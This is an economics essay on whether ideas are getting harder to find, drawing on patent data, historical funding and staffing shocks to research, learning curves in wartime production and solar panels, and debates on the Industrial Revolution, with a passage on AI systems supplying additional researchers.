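### Is a patent a fair count of an idea?

Patents are an imperfect count of ideas. Firms keep some inventions secret, and they take out some patents mainly to block competitors. The patent office may also approve more applications in one decade than in another. A rise in patents per dollar of research spending could mean that firms are finding more ideas, or only that they are patenting more of what they find.

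Fort and colleagues tried to account for patent quality by counting how often other firms' patents cited each patent within five years. They also counted breakthroughs, which are patents whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Citations per R&D dollar rose, then levelled off in the final decade. Breakthroughs per R&D dollar rose sharply during the personal computer and internet boom, then fell, but ended above their starting level.

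Patents became a better guide to firms' growth, which suggests that firms were not increasingly patenting trivial ideas. Between 1977 and 1982, firms whose stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster had 1.2 points faster growth in sales per worker. Between 2012 and 2017, the difference was 3.7 points. This doesn't prove that patents caused the growth, since a firm that is doing well can afford more research and more patent lawyers. The figures also leave out ideas that firms never patent.

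Patents therefore seem decent for comparing firms at one time but less reliable for comparing the 1970s with the 2010s. Corn yields and transistor counts don't depend on patent law. Economists have also used patent counts on both sides of this dispute. In the 1980s and 1990s, they cited falling patents per researcher as evidence that ideas were getting harder to find, and they built some of the early models of rising difficulty to explain that fall.

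### How far the two findings conflict

Bloom and colleagues report that research productivity across the American economy fell 41-fold from the 1930s to the 2000s, but only 1.7-fold from the 1980s to the 2000s. Most of the longer decline happened before Fort and colleagues' patent data begin, so they don't test it. The fall in chip research productivity, which continued until 2014, overlaps with their data much more.

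The two teams also measure ideas differently. Bloom and colleagues count an idea as something that raises technology by a fixed percentage. If every patent did that, rising patents per dollar would directly contradict their finding. But each patent might instead add a fixed amount to the stock of ideas. In that case, if patents per unit of research rose by half while the stock doubled, the percentage that each unit of research adds to the stock would fall by a quarter, which corresponds to a β of about 0.4. Ideas would still be getting harder to find by Bloom and colleagues' definition, but much more slowly than a β of 3.4 implies.

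Fort and colleagues' growth estimates fit the second reading better. The estimates relate a firm's growth to the percentage increase in its stock of patents. If that relationship is steady, a firm with 300 patents needs about 30 new ones to grow as much as it did from 10 new ones when it had 100. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that, in their results, more R&D predicts more patents each year but not necessarily faster percentage growth in the stock.

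They attribute the disappointing growth mainly to other causes. Sales of patenting firms grew by about 70 percent in total over the eight five-year periods from 1977 to 2017. Growth in patents predicts 19 points of that and growth in employment 26. The remaining 25 points reflect firms' size and age and whatever affected all firms at once. This remainder was 8 points in 2002–07, −3 in 2007–12 and −1 in 2012–17. It had been even lower in 1977–82, at −15, so growth unrelated to patents peaked in the middle of the period rather than declining throughout. The peak is partly an artefact of the sales data, which first included finance firms in 1992.

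One explanation Fort and colleagues suggest is that firms now benefit less from each other's ideas, perhaps because large firms have become better at keeping competitors out. Each idea would then do less for the economy, even if its owner gained as much from it as before. Fort and colleagues count only sales by firms' American establishments, so their data would also miss some of the gains from ideas used in foreign factories. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* makes the related argument that ideas may have become harder to sell.

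The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* uses Fort and colleagues' results to question whether adding many AI researchers would be enough to speed up growth. The answer depends on what caused the weak growth after 2007, and Fort and colleagues' estimates can't separate reduced learning between firms from the financial crisis, regulation or anything else that affected all firms at the same time.

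## What happened when research gained or lost money, people or equipment

Wars, purges and votes in Congress have sometimes caused sudden changes in researchers' funding, staff or equipment, for reasons that had little to do with how promising the research was. "Investment" here means research budgets, except in the study of bombed universities, where it means the buildings researchers work in.

### What research money buys

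In data from the US National Science Foundation, about 70 percent of R&D spending goes to labour and the rest to equipment, materials, buildings and everything else. Howitt's figure for American companies in 1999 was only 44.8 percent, probably in part because it covers only pay, while the 70 percent also includes benefits and other staff costs. Fieldhouse and Mertens note that official figures for government R&D leave out most spending on major facilities. Equipment's share is therefore larger than it appears in fields that depend on telescopes or particle accelerators.

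If laboratories spend their money sensibly, these shares indicate how much a little more of each input would add to research output, as capital's share of income does for economic output in growth accounting. One percent more researchers would raise research output by about 0.7 percent, and 1 percent more of everything else would raise it by about 0.3 percent. But the shares don't show which input is scarce. If σ is below 1, a shortage of researchers raises their pay enough to increase labour's share, and a glut of researchers reduces that share.

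### German departments that lost scientists or buildings

In April 1933, the new Nazi government passed a law to remove Jews and political opponents from public jobs, including university posts. About 15 percent of Germany's academic physicists, chemists and mathematicians lost their positions. Göttingen lost Max Born, James Franck, Emmy Noether and Richard Courant, while many departments lost nobody. During the Second World War, Allied bombs destroyed university buildings, again hitting some departments hard and missing others.

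Comparing departments that have more scientists or better buildings with those that have less usually isn't very informative, because a department that does good work attracts both people and money. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, used the dismissals and the bombs to get around this problem. The government chose whom to dismiss by ancestry and politics, not by the prospects of their research, and bombing was so inaccurate that whether a chemistry institute burned was largely a matter of luck. He followed departments in the three subjects from the 1920s to 1980 and compared changes in output between those that lost a lot and those that lost little.

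Losing 10 percent of a department's scientists reduced its output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, while losing 10 percent of its buildings reduced it by 0.05. A standard deviation measures how widely output varies between departments. If output followed a bell curve, a department at the 50th percentile would fall to about the 42nd after losing 10 percent of its scientists, and to about the 48th after losing 10 percent of its buildings.

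Bombed departments had recovered by the early 1960s, but departments that had lost scientists were still producing less in 1980, almost 50 years after the dismissals. Losing star scientists did much more harm than losing others, which Waldinger explains by their role in attracting other successful scientists. After Göttingen lost Born, for example, it missed out on some of the people who would later have come to work with him.

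Somebody paid to rebuild the bombed departments, so their quick recovery doesn't mean that buildings were unimportant. Money could end a shortage of buildings within about 15 years, but it couldn't end a shortage of outstanding scientists in that time.

Losing people had four times the effect of losing buildings. In a simple model of research, that ratio implies a weight of about 80 percent on people and 20 percent on buildings, not far from the 70/30 split in research budgets. The comparison is rough because the dismissed scientists were better than average, which exaggerates the weight on people, and because instruments could sometimes survive when buildings did not.

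Losses of 10 percent are too small to show how easily people and equipment can replace each other (σ). The table uses the formula that Whitfill and Wu apply to AI research, but with weights of 80 percent on people and 20 percent on equipment.

| σ | Output lost with 10% less equipment | Output lost with 90% less equipment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.2% | 64% |
| 1 | 2.1% | 37% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 25% |

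The value of σ barely changes the loss from having 10 percent less equipment, but greatly changes the loss from having 90 percent less. A company that used AI to multiply its researchers by ten, without buying more equipment, would cut equipment per researcher by 90 percent. Some German departments did lose most of their buildings, but Waldinger's estimate is an average effect per 10 percent lost, so it doesn't show whether losing the last laboratory did more harm than losing the first.

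The result is least reliable for fields that need expensive equipment. In 1933, a mathematician needed a library and a blackboard, and a physicist could still do leading experiments on a laboratory bench. Bombing a modern particle accelerator would probably set physics back for longer than bombing one of those laboratories did.

Many of the dismissed scientists continued their work abroad, so what their departments lost wasn't necessarily lost to the world. The United States gained researchers who were in short supply, and Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Waldinger found in 2014 that American patenting rose by 31 percent in the fields of chemistry where the refugees worked.

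Adding researchers has not always had that effect. After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than a thousand of its mathematicians emigrated, many to the United States. George Borjas and Kirk Doran found in 2012 that American mathematicians who worked on the same topics as the newcomers then published less, and that some moved to less prestigious universities. They found no sign that the total output of American mathematics had risen much. Mathematicians need hardly any equipment, but the number of university jobs had not grown to match the arrivals.

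### Cut off from foreign ideas

Researchers also need the results of earlier research, which are nonrival but useful only to people who can get them. When the First World War began in 1914, journals and letters largely stopped moving between the two sides. After the war, scientists from the Allied countries boycotted their German and Austrian colleagues until the mid-1920s.

*Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (2018), by Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Waldinger, compared scientists who had relied on leading research from abroad with those who had relied on leading research from home. After 1914, those who had relied on foreign research published fewer papers in top journals and produced less research that earned Nobel Prize nominations. They also introduced fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents, so the damage probably reached technology too.

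The drop in output depended heavily on the quality of the missing research. It was twice as large for scientists who had relied on the top 1 percent of foreign papers as for those who had relied on the top 3 percent. The most prestigious scientists had the largest drops.

War also took staff and money away from laboratories, but it did so for both groups of scientists. The comparison would mislead only if those who relied on foreign research lost more staff and money than the others, for example because the army needed their skills. The missing input was knowledge, which a bigger budget or better equipment would not easily have replaced.

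The harm from losing access to existing knowledge seems to conflict with the evidence that ideas get harder to find. In the idea production function, a β above 1 means that as technology advances, the same research effort produces less new technology in absolute terms, not just in percentages. But β combines two effects. Earlier discoveries give researchers better tools, but they also leave fewer easy discoveries to make. A German chemist who couldn't read British journals lost the tools but had no more easy discoveries left to make, because the British had already made them.

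The wartime result therefore can't be used to estimate β for the whole world. It is more relevant to a country, a company or a laboratory that loses access to what its rivals know.

### A flood of wartime money

During the Second World War, the American government suddenly gave researchers far more money than they had ever had. The Office of Scientific Research and Development, led by the engineer Vannevar Bush, paid universities and companies to work on urgent problems such as radar and the mass production of penicillin.

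Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, collected data on all the inventions this agency funded. They found that the wartime money helped create technology clusters across the country, with more new high-tech companies and more high-tech jobs. The effects lasted until at least the 1970s, long after the agency had closed. They attribute this mostly to self-reinforcing growth, in which skilled engineers attract companies that then attract more engineers. Losing Waldinger's star scientists had a similar effect in reverse, making a department less attractive to others.

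Money was probably the scarce input before the Second World War, when American universities got little federal funding for research. Scientists soon became scarce instead. The radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had to recruit physicists from all over the country, and the war interrupted the training of new ones. In his 1945 report to the president, Vannevar Bush warned that the number of trained scientists would limit what American research could achieve.

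It is hard to say how much the country as a whole gained, because a cluster in one county may have drawn engineers away from another. The local gains would then add up to more than the national gain. Besides money, researchers in the wartime programme had a clear goal and a customer who would buy whatever worked, and radar built on physics that scientists had developed in peacetime. A similar budget without those advantages might have achieved less.

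### Research budgets and national productivity

Clancy, in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*, points out that one government programme may not represent public research in general. Fieldhouse and Mertens therefore studied federal research budgets from the late 1940s on and measured what happened to productivity across the whole business sector.

Congress sometimes changes research budgets because of a recession or an energy crisis, which can itself affect productivity. Fieldhouse and Mertens examined 257 large changes in the budgets of five agencies between 1947 and 2019. They read budget documents, presidential speeches, committee reports and newspapers to find out why each change happened, and set aside 46 that responded to short-run economic conditions. Most of the others had more specific motives, such as catching up with the Soviet Union after it launched the Sputnik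 satellite, or reducing deaths from cancer.

They then followed productivity for 15 years after each change. They also controlled for earlier productivity trends and technology companies' share prices, in case Congress was funding fields that investors already expected to do well.

Agencies spend new money gradually, so the stock of government-funded research did not peak until 8 to 10 years after the budget vote. TFP showed no clear change for several years and then rose slowly. When a budget increase for non-military research raised the total stock of government-funded research by 1 percent at its peak, TFP was about 0.2 percent higher after 15 years.

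Part of that gain came from other public investment, because state and local governments also built more schools, universities, roads and power systems after federal research budgets rose. After removing the estimated effect of this infrastructure, Fieldhouse and Mertens concluded that 1 percent more government research capital raises output by about 0.11 percent.

The stock of government research has averaged only 6.6 percent of a year's GDP since World War II, so even a small gain in output can be a large return on it. For every $100 of GDP, increasing the stock by 1 percent costs 6.6 cents and eventually adds about 11 cents of output a year, a return of about 167 percent. *The Returns to Government R&D* gives a range of 140 to 210 percent, down from 150 to 300 percent in its first version.

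Returns this high mean that a shortage of money was holding back non-military research. The estimates don't show whether laboratories needed the money more for people or for equipment. But the number of researchers and the number of new doctorates in science and engineering both rose after budget increases, so at least some of the money paid for additional people.

The evidence that military research raises productivity is much weaker. Fieldhouse and Mertens found little sign of a gain within 15 years. Military money mostly pays for developing products rather than for basic research, and secrecy keeps other firms from learning from the results. Fieldhouse and Mertens do mention a study of OECD countries by Moretti and colleagues, which found that military research raised productivity.

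Their results cover the whole economy, which makes them more useful here than a study of one subject or town. But NASA received most of the additional non-military money, followed by the National Institutes of Health, which fund medical research, so the average return may not apply to spending in other fields. Fifteen years is also too short to tell a growth effect from a level effect.

Fieldhouse and Mertens cite two other studies that found similar effects with different methods. Dyèvre (2024) linked government-funded patents to listed companies and concluded that falling government research explains about a third of the post-war slowdown in TFP growth. Babina and colleagues found that cuts in federal grants to universities led to fewer publications and fewer high-tech start-ups.

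### When extra money becomes extra pay

Money can't buy much more research if there is nobody to hire. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, argued that this was a serious problem for American policy. Most research money pays for people, and the number of researchers grows slowly in response to higher pay, so much of an increase in government funding raises the salaries of existing researchers.

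Suppose a field employs 1,000 researchers at $100,000 each and has no other costs. The government adds $20 million to the field's $100 million budget. If no new researchers are available, laboratories compete for the existing ones until pay reaches $120,000. Spending rises by 20 percent, but the amount of research doesn't change.

Using survey data on scientists' pay, Goolsbee found that government research spending raised wages significantly, particularly for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work was closely tied to defence. Virginia Postrel reported in her column *rerouting the pork barrel* that mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who had little to do with defence, didn't get the same raises. This makes it less likely that pay rose because of something that affected all engineers.

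He concluded that, because of the higher wages, the usual estimates of how well research funding works could be 30 to 50 percent too high. A programme that seemed to have produced 150 inventions would then really have produced between 100 and 115.

Higher pay also affects companies that get no government money. A computer manufacturer has to match what a defence contractor offers an electrical engineer, so its own research becomes more expensive and it may do less. Fieldhouse and Mertens found that private research spending rose after government budgets increased. This does not necessarily contradict Goolsbee, because spending also rises when companies pay the same people more.

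Their finding that the number of researchers rose is better evidence. The two results also cover different lengths of time. An aerospace company can't hire engineers who haven't been trained yet, but over 15 years more students can choose engineering, so extra money may go largely into pay at first and into additional research later.

The supply of researchers may still respond slowly. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?*, suspected that students had too little information to respond to higher pay. He had an assistant request information from 60 leading American graduate programmes in science and engineering, and none reported what their graduates earned, whereas seven out of ten business schools did so in their first reply.

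Romer also estimated how many more workers it would take to raise American research spending by one percent of GDP, then about $100 billion a year. If each worker cost $200,000 a year to hire and equip, it would take about 500,000. He thought governments should spend more on training scientists rather than rely only on subsidies to the companies that employ them.

Fernández-Villaverde, Yu and Zanetti (2025), in *Defensive Hiring and Creative Destruction*, also found that the supply of research workers in the United States responds little to pay. They argue that established firms can therefore protect themselves by hiring researchers who might otherwise help a competitor replace them. The extra research spending would then slow technological progress, because it would keep scarce researchers away from competitors.

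Scarcity of this kind can also distort Bloom and colleagues' measure of research effort, which uses the general wage of skilled workers. If pay rises for physicists but not for other graduates, measured effort rises even if the amount of research stays the same, and research productivity seems to fall. This could explain only a small part of the 23-fold rise in American research effort since the 1930s, because physicists' pay has not risen nearly that much relative to other graduates' pay.

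Goolsbee's evidence is strongest for sudden increases in funding in fields with specialised staff. It is less relevant to slow growth in research over many decades, because universities can train more people in that time and countries can recruit from abroad.

### If AI supplied the researchers

AI could remove the shortage of researchers that worried Goolsbee and Romer, because a company can copy an AI system as many times as its chips allow instead of waiting many years for a new physicist to train. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), worldwide research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. If AI systems could do researchers' work, a larger research budget would no longer have to go into higher pay.

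Suppose a field spends 70 percent of its budget on researchers and 30 percent on equipment and materials, with σ equal to 1, and its budget rises by 20 percent. If the field can't find more researchers, researchers' pay rises by 20 percent, the field buys 20 percent more equipment and materials, and research output grows by only 5.6 percent. If AI provides additional researchers at the old price, the field can buy 20 percent more of everything, and research output grows by 20 percent.

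That assumes the price of equipment stays the same. If all laboratories could suddenly get as many researchers as they wanted, they would compete for the same microscopes, chips and patients for clinical trials. Money that used to raise the pay of scarce physicists would instead raise the price of equipment, at least until manufacturers could produce more.

If the number of researchers rose tenfold and equipment stayed fixed, this field's research output would rise 5-fold with σ at 1 but only 2.7-fold with σ at 0.5. At the lower σ, output could not rise more than 3.3-fold however many researchers were added. Labour's share of the value of research inputs would also fall from 70 percent to 19 percent, so the present share is a poor guide to how much researchers would add once they were plentiful. None of the historical shocks multiplied a field's researchers tenfold while leaving its equipment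 unchanged, so σ is still unknown over the range that matters most for AI.

The effect would also differ between fields. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts faster progress in mathematics, computer science and computational biology, where researchers can get far by reasoning or simulation, than in particle physics or drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive. The best historical evidence that people matter more than buildings comes from German mathematics, physics and chemistry departments in the 1930s. Their work depended much less on costly equipment than particle physics or drug development does today.

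## What made particular technologies cheaper

Some technologies seem to get cheaper simply because people make a lot of them. In 1936 the American engineer Theodore Wright published a paper on the cost of building aeroplanes. Each time the total number built doubled, the cost fell by about 20 percent. Economists call this pattern a learning curve, or Wright's law, and write it as

unit cost = cost of the first unit × Z^(−b)

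where Z is experience, meaning the number of units built so far. (Wright's own version, according to *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*, used the average labour cost of all the aeroplanes built up to that point.) A fall of 20 percent per doubling means that b is about 0.32. If the first aeroplane costs $1 million, the second costs $800,000, the fourth $640,000, and the 1,024th, after ten doublings, about $107,000. That is 11 percent of the original cost. Another ten doublings would take more than a million aeroplanes, so the savings slow down unless production keeps growing.

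If experience makes a technology cheaper, spending on production creates technology as a by-product, as in Arrow's model of learning by doing. A government could then make a new technology competitive by buying a lot of it early, without paying for any research. "Investment" here mostly means spending on production, including factories and machines, though research budgets also matter for solar panels.

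Wright himself was more cautious. Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, notes that Wright avoided calling his result a learning curve. According to *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016), Wright attributed the fall in labour costs partly to workers' growing experience and partly to better tools, which are ordinary capital. He also studied only factories that kept making the same design.

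People in factories do learn. Levitt, List and Syverson studied a car plant where, according to the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, the average number of defects per car fell by more than 80 percent in eight weeks. A second shift, whose workers had spent a week watching the first, started without the high defect rate. Over the rest of the study, though, the first shift's defects fell by only another 10 percent. Learning that slows this soon can't by itself explain why some products keep getting cheaper for decades.

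### Experience or the passing of time

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested Wright's law on cost and production data for 62 technologies. The main alternative was a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by the same percentage every year regardless of production. Wright's law forecast costs only slightly better. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress* (2017) again found only a slight advantage for Wright's law, and when one law's forecast was too high, the other's usually was too.

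The two laws perform so similarly because production tends to grow exponentially, as Nagy and colleagues also found. If production has long grown by 25 percent a year, experience also grows by 25 percent a year and doubles about every three years. If each doubling cuts cost by 20 percent, cost falls by about 7 percent a year, just as it would if time alone reduced it at that rate.

Random ups and downs in production don't help much. In this example, experience equals five years of current output. If a strike halves production for a year, experience ends up only 10 percent lower than it would have been, and by Wright's law cost is only about 3 percent higher. Ordinary changes in the price of materials could easily hide an increase that small.

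If a government bought enough of a technology this year to double its cumulative production, Wright's law predicts an immediate 20 percent fall in cost, while Moore's law predicts no extra fall.

Cause and effect can also run the other way, because cheaper goods sell better. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down*, explain the problem with a model that William Nordhaus published in 2014. If production grows steadily, an economist who compares cost with experience will measure

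measured b = (a + b d) / (d + a ε)

where a is the yearly fall in cost that would happen anyway, d is the yearly growth in demand at a constant price, and ε is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. Suppose that nobody learns anything from production, so the true b is 0. Cost falls by 5 percent a year for other reasons, demand would grow by 5 percent a year at a constant price, and ε is 2. Sales then grow by about 15 percent a year, and the measured b is 5/15, or 0.33. That is almost exactly Wright's learning curve, without any learning.

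### The Second World War

To separate the effect of experience on costs from the effect of time, economists need cases where production changed for reasons other than cost, and preferably fell as well as rose. American arms production in the Second World War met both conditions. Defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942. Orders followed the needs of the battlefield, and a War Department review board wrote in 1943 that "the criterion is not low costs but victory".

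Ford, for example, started making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943 and reached 400 a month by September. Production then fell sharply by the spring of 1944, but the hours of labour per car kept falling. If the savings had come from the scale of production, they should have shrunk when production fell. This suggests that scale wasn't the cause, but it doesn't show whether the savings came from experience or the passage of time, because both kept increasing.

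Lafond and colleagues report that Mishina found productivity at Boeing's B-17 bomber plant in Seattle stopped improving once production slowed. They did not find the same pattern in their own data, which cover hundreds of products whose production rose and fell at different times. The table shows their main results.

| Data | Average monthly fall in cost | Fall in cost per doubling of experience | Share of the total fall due to time |
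|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours for ships, aircraft and vehicles (152 series) | 6.6% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs of 523 military products | 0.8% | 4% | 60% |
| War Department contract prices | 0.8% | 7% | 54% |

Lafond and colleagues conclude that experience and time contributed roughly equally to the fall in cost, and the published version of *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down* (2022) gives much the same result. The result for labour hours is the most robust. For contract prices, the effect of experience disappears if each branch of the War Department has its own time trend, though that estimate is very imprecise. The results also depend on how much the factories had produced before the war, which the researchers often had to guess. Under any plausible guess, time accounts for at most about 70 percent of the fall in cost.

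Large government orders therefore probably made weapons cheaper, but the savings were much smaller than learning-by-doing models need for permanent growth. Those models need a φ of 1, which means that each doubling of experience halves the cost. Wright's 20 percent saving per doubling corresponds to a φ of about 0.3, and the wartime estimates correspond to a φ between 0.06 and 0.22. These figures cover only savings on the product itself, not anything that other industries learned from it.

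The estimates also don't separate research from learning on the job. They count savings as experience if a company did more research because it was selling more tanks, but as time if government scientists or another industry found a better method. Lafond and colleagues could not find data on monthly research spending for individual products, so they don't estimate how much research contributed.

### Learning or better equipment in the shipyards

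Labour hours are a poor measure of learning when factories are also getting more equipment. Suppose a shipyard triples its capital per worker while its workers learn nothing. With a capital share of 1/3, output per worker rises by 44 percent, and hours per ship fall by 31 percent. A plot of hours per ship against the number of ships built would still look like a learning curve.

The effects of investment seem to have been mistaken for learning in the case of the Liberty ships, the cargo ships that American yards built in large numbers during the Second World War. Rapping (1965) concluded that the large fall in labour hours per ship came from learning. Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn*, used records in the National Archives to measure how much the yards had invested, and the estimated rate of learning changed once he included this capital. Lafond and colleagues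 summarise his result as showing that economists had greatly overestimated learning, and that most of the improvement came from added capital.

Thompson also found that part of the measured improvement came from lower quality. A yard can reduce its hours per ship by working carelessly, without getting better at building ships.

The same problem probably affects the first row of the table. Labour hours fell about eight times as fast as total costs, and Lafond and colleagues suggest this was partly because factories were adding capital. (The labour data also come mostly from aircraft, which improved unusually fast.) The 14 percent fall per doubling therefore probably overstates what people learned from production.

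Some of the improvement that economists attribute to time may also have come from equipment, which would make it embodied technical change. When Bahk and Gort accounted for the age of factories' capital in a 1993 study, the effect of time disappeared or even reversed.

### Taking a solar panel's cost apart

Solar panels are the best-known modern example of a learning curve. Since the 1970s, their cost has fallen by about 20 percent with each doubling of the total capacity produced. In *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018) looked for the reasons by calculating what a panel costs to make instead of fitting a curve. In 2015 dollars, a panel cost $29.07 per watt of capacity in 1980, $4.08 in 2001 and $1.08 in 2012, when their data end.

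Their cost equation is, in simplified form,

cost per watt = (silicon + other materials + factory costs) / (watts × yield)

The costs and watts are per panel, and yield is the share of production good enough to sell. Factory costs include labour, electricity, maintenance and wear on equipment. Kavlak and colleagues assume that these costs fall by about 17 percent per panel each time a factory's size doubles. Efficiency, the share of sunlight that a panel turns into electricity, rose from 8 to 15.2 percent. This lowered every part of the cost per watt, because a panel made with the same silicon, glass and labour produced almost twice as much power.

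Savings are hard to divide between changes that happen together. Suppose a panel costs $4 per watt, and engineers halve the cost of making it and double its power. The cost falls to $1 per watt. Whichever change is counted first saves $2 and the other saves $1, so the split depends on an arbitrary order. Kavlak and colleagues avoid this by treating the changes as gradual and simultaneous, which here attributes $1.50 to each.

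They then judged what had caused each change. They counted an improvement as research if it needed a laboratory or an experimental production line, as learning by doing if it came in small steps from routine manufacturing, and as economies of scale if it came from larger factories or bulk buying.

| What changed | Share of fall in cost, 1980–2001 | Share of fall in cost, 2001–2012 | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
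| Higher efficiency | 24% | 12% | Research |
| Cheaper materials other than silicon | 22% | 14% | Half research, half scale |
| Cheaper silicon | 18% | 3% | Chip industry until 2001, then scale |
| Thinner wafers (slices of silicon) and less waste | 15% | 8% | Research |
| Larger wafers | 11% | 16% | Research |
| Larger factories | 8% | 36% | Scale |
| Fewer rejects | 7% | 7% | Learning by doing |
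| Other factory costs | −5% | 4% | Unclear |

Over the whole period, research accounted for 59 percent of the fall in cost, scale for 22 percent and learning by doing for 7 percent. Research's share fell from about 61 percent before 2001 to 43 percent afterwards, while scale's share rose from 19 to 46 percent. Kavlak and colleagues describe scale as approaching research in importance after 2001, but adding up their figures puts scale slightly ahead.

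The totals for the whole period mostly reflect the years before 2001, when $25 of the $28 fall in cost happened. In percentage terms, cost fell faster after 2001, by about 11 percent a year compared with 9 percent before. If each halving of cost counted equally, scale would account for about 30 percent of the fall over the whole period and research for about 54 percent.

Learning by doing has a small share partly because it is defined narrowly. Kavlak and colleagues acknowledge that routine manufacturing may also have helped make wafers larger and thinner. Crediting learning by doing with all of the resulting savings would raise its share from 7 to about 32 percent and lower research's to about 34 percent. That assumption is extreme, but it shows how much the split depends on judgments about where improvements came from.

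The results also depend on the cost equation. Nemet had earlier attributed 46 percent of the savings between 1980 and 2001 to larger factories, while Kavlak and colleagues attribute 8 percent. Nemet assumed that all costs depended on factory size and left out the falling price of materials other than silicon. Kavlak and colleagues assume that only factory costs depend on size, which seems more realistic because a larger factory doesn't need less glass for each panel.

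Research and scale also made each other more useful. The cost equation implies that if factories had been as large in 1980 as they were in 2012, with nothing else changed, a panel would have cost about $22 per watt instead of $29. If factories had stayed at their 1980 size while everything else changed, a panel in 2012 would have cost about $2.30 per watt instead of $1.08. Larger factories would therefore have cut the cost of the inefficient panels of 1980 by only about a quarter, but they cut the cost of the 2012 panels by more than half.

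### When sales pay for research

A solar company that sells more panels has more money for research and more to gain from it. Government subsidies for solar electricity therefore encouraged research as well as larger factories. Kavlak and colleagues estimate that policies of this kind were responsible for about 60 percent of the fall in panel costs between 1980 and 2012. Companies paid for roughly half of the research, so the estimate includes half of the savings from research and all of the savings from scale and learning by doing. Without the savings from company research, it would be about 30 percent.

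The estimate of 60 percent probably overstates the effect of the subsidies. It assumes that companies would have done no research and built no larger factories without them, and that a dollar of company research lowered costs as much as a dollar of public research. Kavlak and colleagues also cite evidence that public research played the dominant role in the 1970s and 1980s, when few people were buying solar panels.

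The chemical industry gives another example of a learning curve that partly reflects research. According to Lafond and colleagues, Sinclair and others found in 2000 that costs followed experience most closely for products on which companies had done specific research projects. Such research is more worthwhile for companies that produce more. A process that saves $1 a tonne is worth $1 million a year to a company that makes a million tonnes a year, but only $10,000 to one that makes 10,000 tonnes.

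The effect of research is easier to separate from the effect of sales when the research comes before any sales or from outside the industry. Funk and Magee found in 2014 that technologies often improve a lot before anyone sells them, and experience in commercial production can't explain those improvements. For solar panels, Kavlak and colleagues estimate that at most 23 percent of the fall in cost came from developments outside the industry. Chip makers, for example, had already worked out how to grow silicon crystals and slice them into wafers, and for years solar companies used the wafers that chip makers rejected.

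Of these technologies, computer chips are the clearest case of improvement through research, since the industry needed 18 times the research effort to maintain the same rate of progress. Solar panels became cheaper mainly through research until 2001, and about equally through research and scale afterwards. Added equipment explains much of the improvement in the Liberty shipyards. For wartime production in general, economists can only say that experience mattered about as much as time.

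These direct causes don't show whether companies would have done the research without the sales. To find out, economists would need a case where sales rose sharply but companies' research budgets did not. Solar subsidies raised both, so about 30 percent of the fall in cost can be credited either to research or to the panel purchases that funded it.

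## The Industrial Revolution and penicillin

Cost records start when somebody first makes a product, so they can't show why nobody made it earlier. For steam engines and penicillin, historians know roughly when the necessary knowledge, skills and money became available, so they can ask which was missing. In this section, "investment" means development spending for steam, ordinary capital in the British growth figures, and both research budgets and factories for penicillin.

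### Prices or knowledge

Between about 1760 and 1830, British inventors developed machines for spinning and weaving cotton, better ways to make iron with coal, and much better steam engines. Allen (2010) argues in *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* that the ideas behind these inventions were often banal and that the hard part was the engineering. Engineering cost money, so people did it where they expected it to be profitable.

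Mechanization paid in Britain because wages were high and coal was cheap. In the eighteenth century, a labourer in north-western Europe earned about four times what a family needed for bare subsistence, while labourers in Florence, Delhi and Beijing earned barely enough to subsist. Suppose a machine adds 2 pence to the cost of a pound of yarn but saves three-quarters of a day's work. It is worth using where a day's work costs 6 pence, but not where it costs 2. The spinning jenny, which let a woman spin in a couple of hours what had taken her a day, fits this pattern. Britain had over 20,000 jennies in 1787, while France had 900 in 1790.

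Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics, gives more weight to knowledge than to investment. The Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025) explains his distinction between knowing how to do something and knowing why it works. Before the Industrial Revolution, craftsmen mostly had recipes without explanations, so their improvements were haphazard and progress tended to stop. A steelmaker who knows that oxygen removes carbon from molten iron can work out what to change when a batch goes wrong, instead of having to guess.

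Mokyr also thinks that Britain had unusually good craftsmen. *‘The Holy Land of Industrialism’* (Mokyr, 2021) estimates that the most skilled made up about 2 percent of the workforce. Without such people, good designs could go unused. A Frenchman called Senot designed a screw-cutting lathe a few years before the English engineer Henry Maudslay did, but nobody built Senot's machine, while Maudslay's business prospered.

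The two views overlap. Allen accepts that high wages weren't enough, because wages were also high in the late Middle Ages, and he agrees that steam power needed seventeenth-century science. Mokyr accepts that science had limited direct practical value before 1800. They differ mainly on whether Britain's advantage was the reward for developing machines or the ability to develop them.

### Skill and wages in the English counties

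*The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* (Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda, 2023) compared growth across English counties between the 1760s and 1830s. Industry grew where wages had been low and mechanical skills high, while literacy, banks and proximity to coal explained little.

Their 2020 working-paper version gives the size of these effects in textiles. They measured skill in the 1790s by counting mechanics and toolmakers aged 60 or over in the 1851 census, by county of birth. A county with 10 percent more of them had about 20 percent more of its men working in textiles in 1831, and a county with 10 percent higher wages had over 40 percent fewer. Skill, wages and access to markets together explain 70 percent of the differences between counties.

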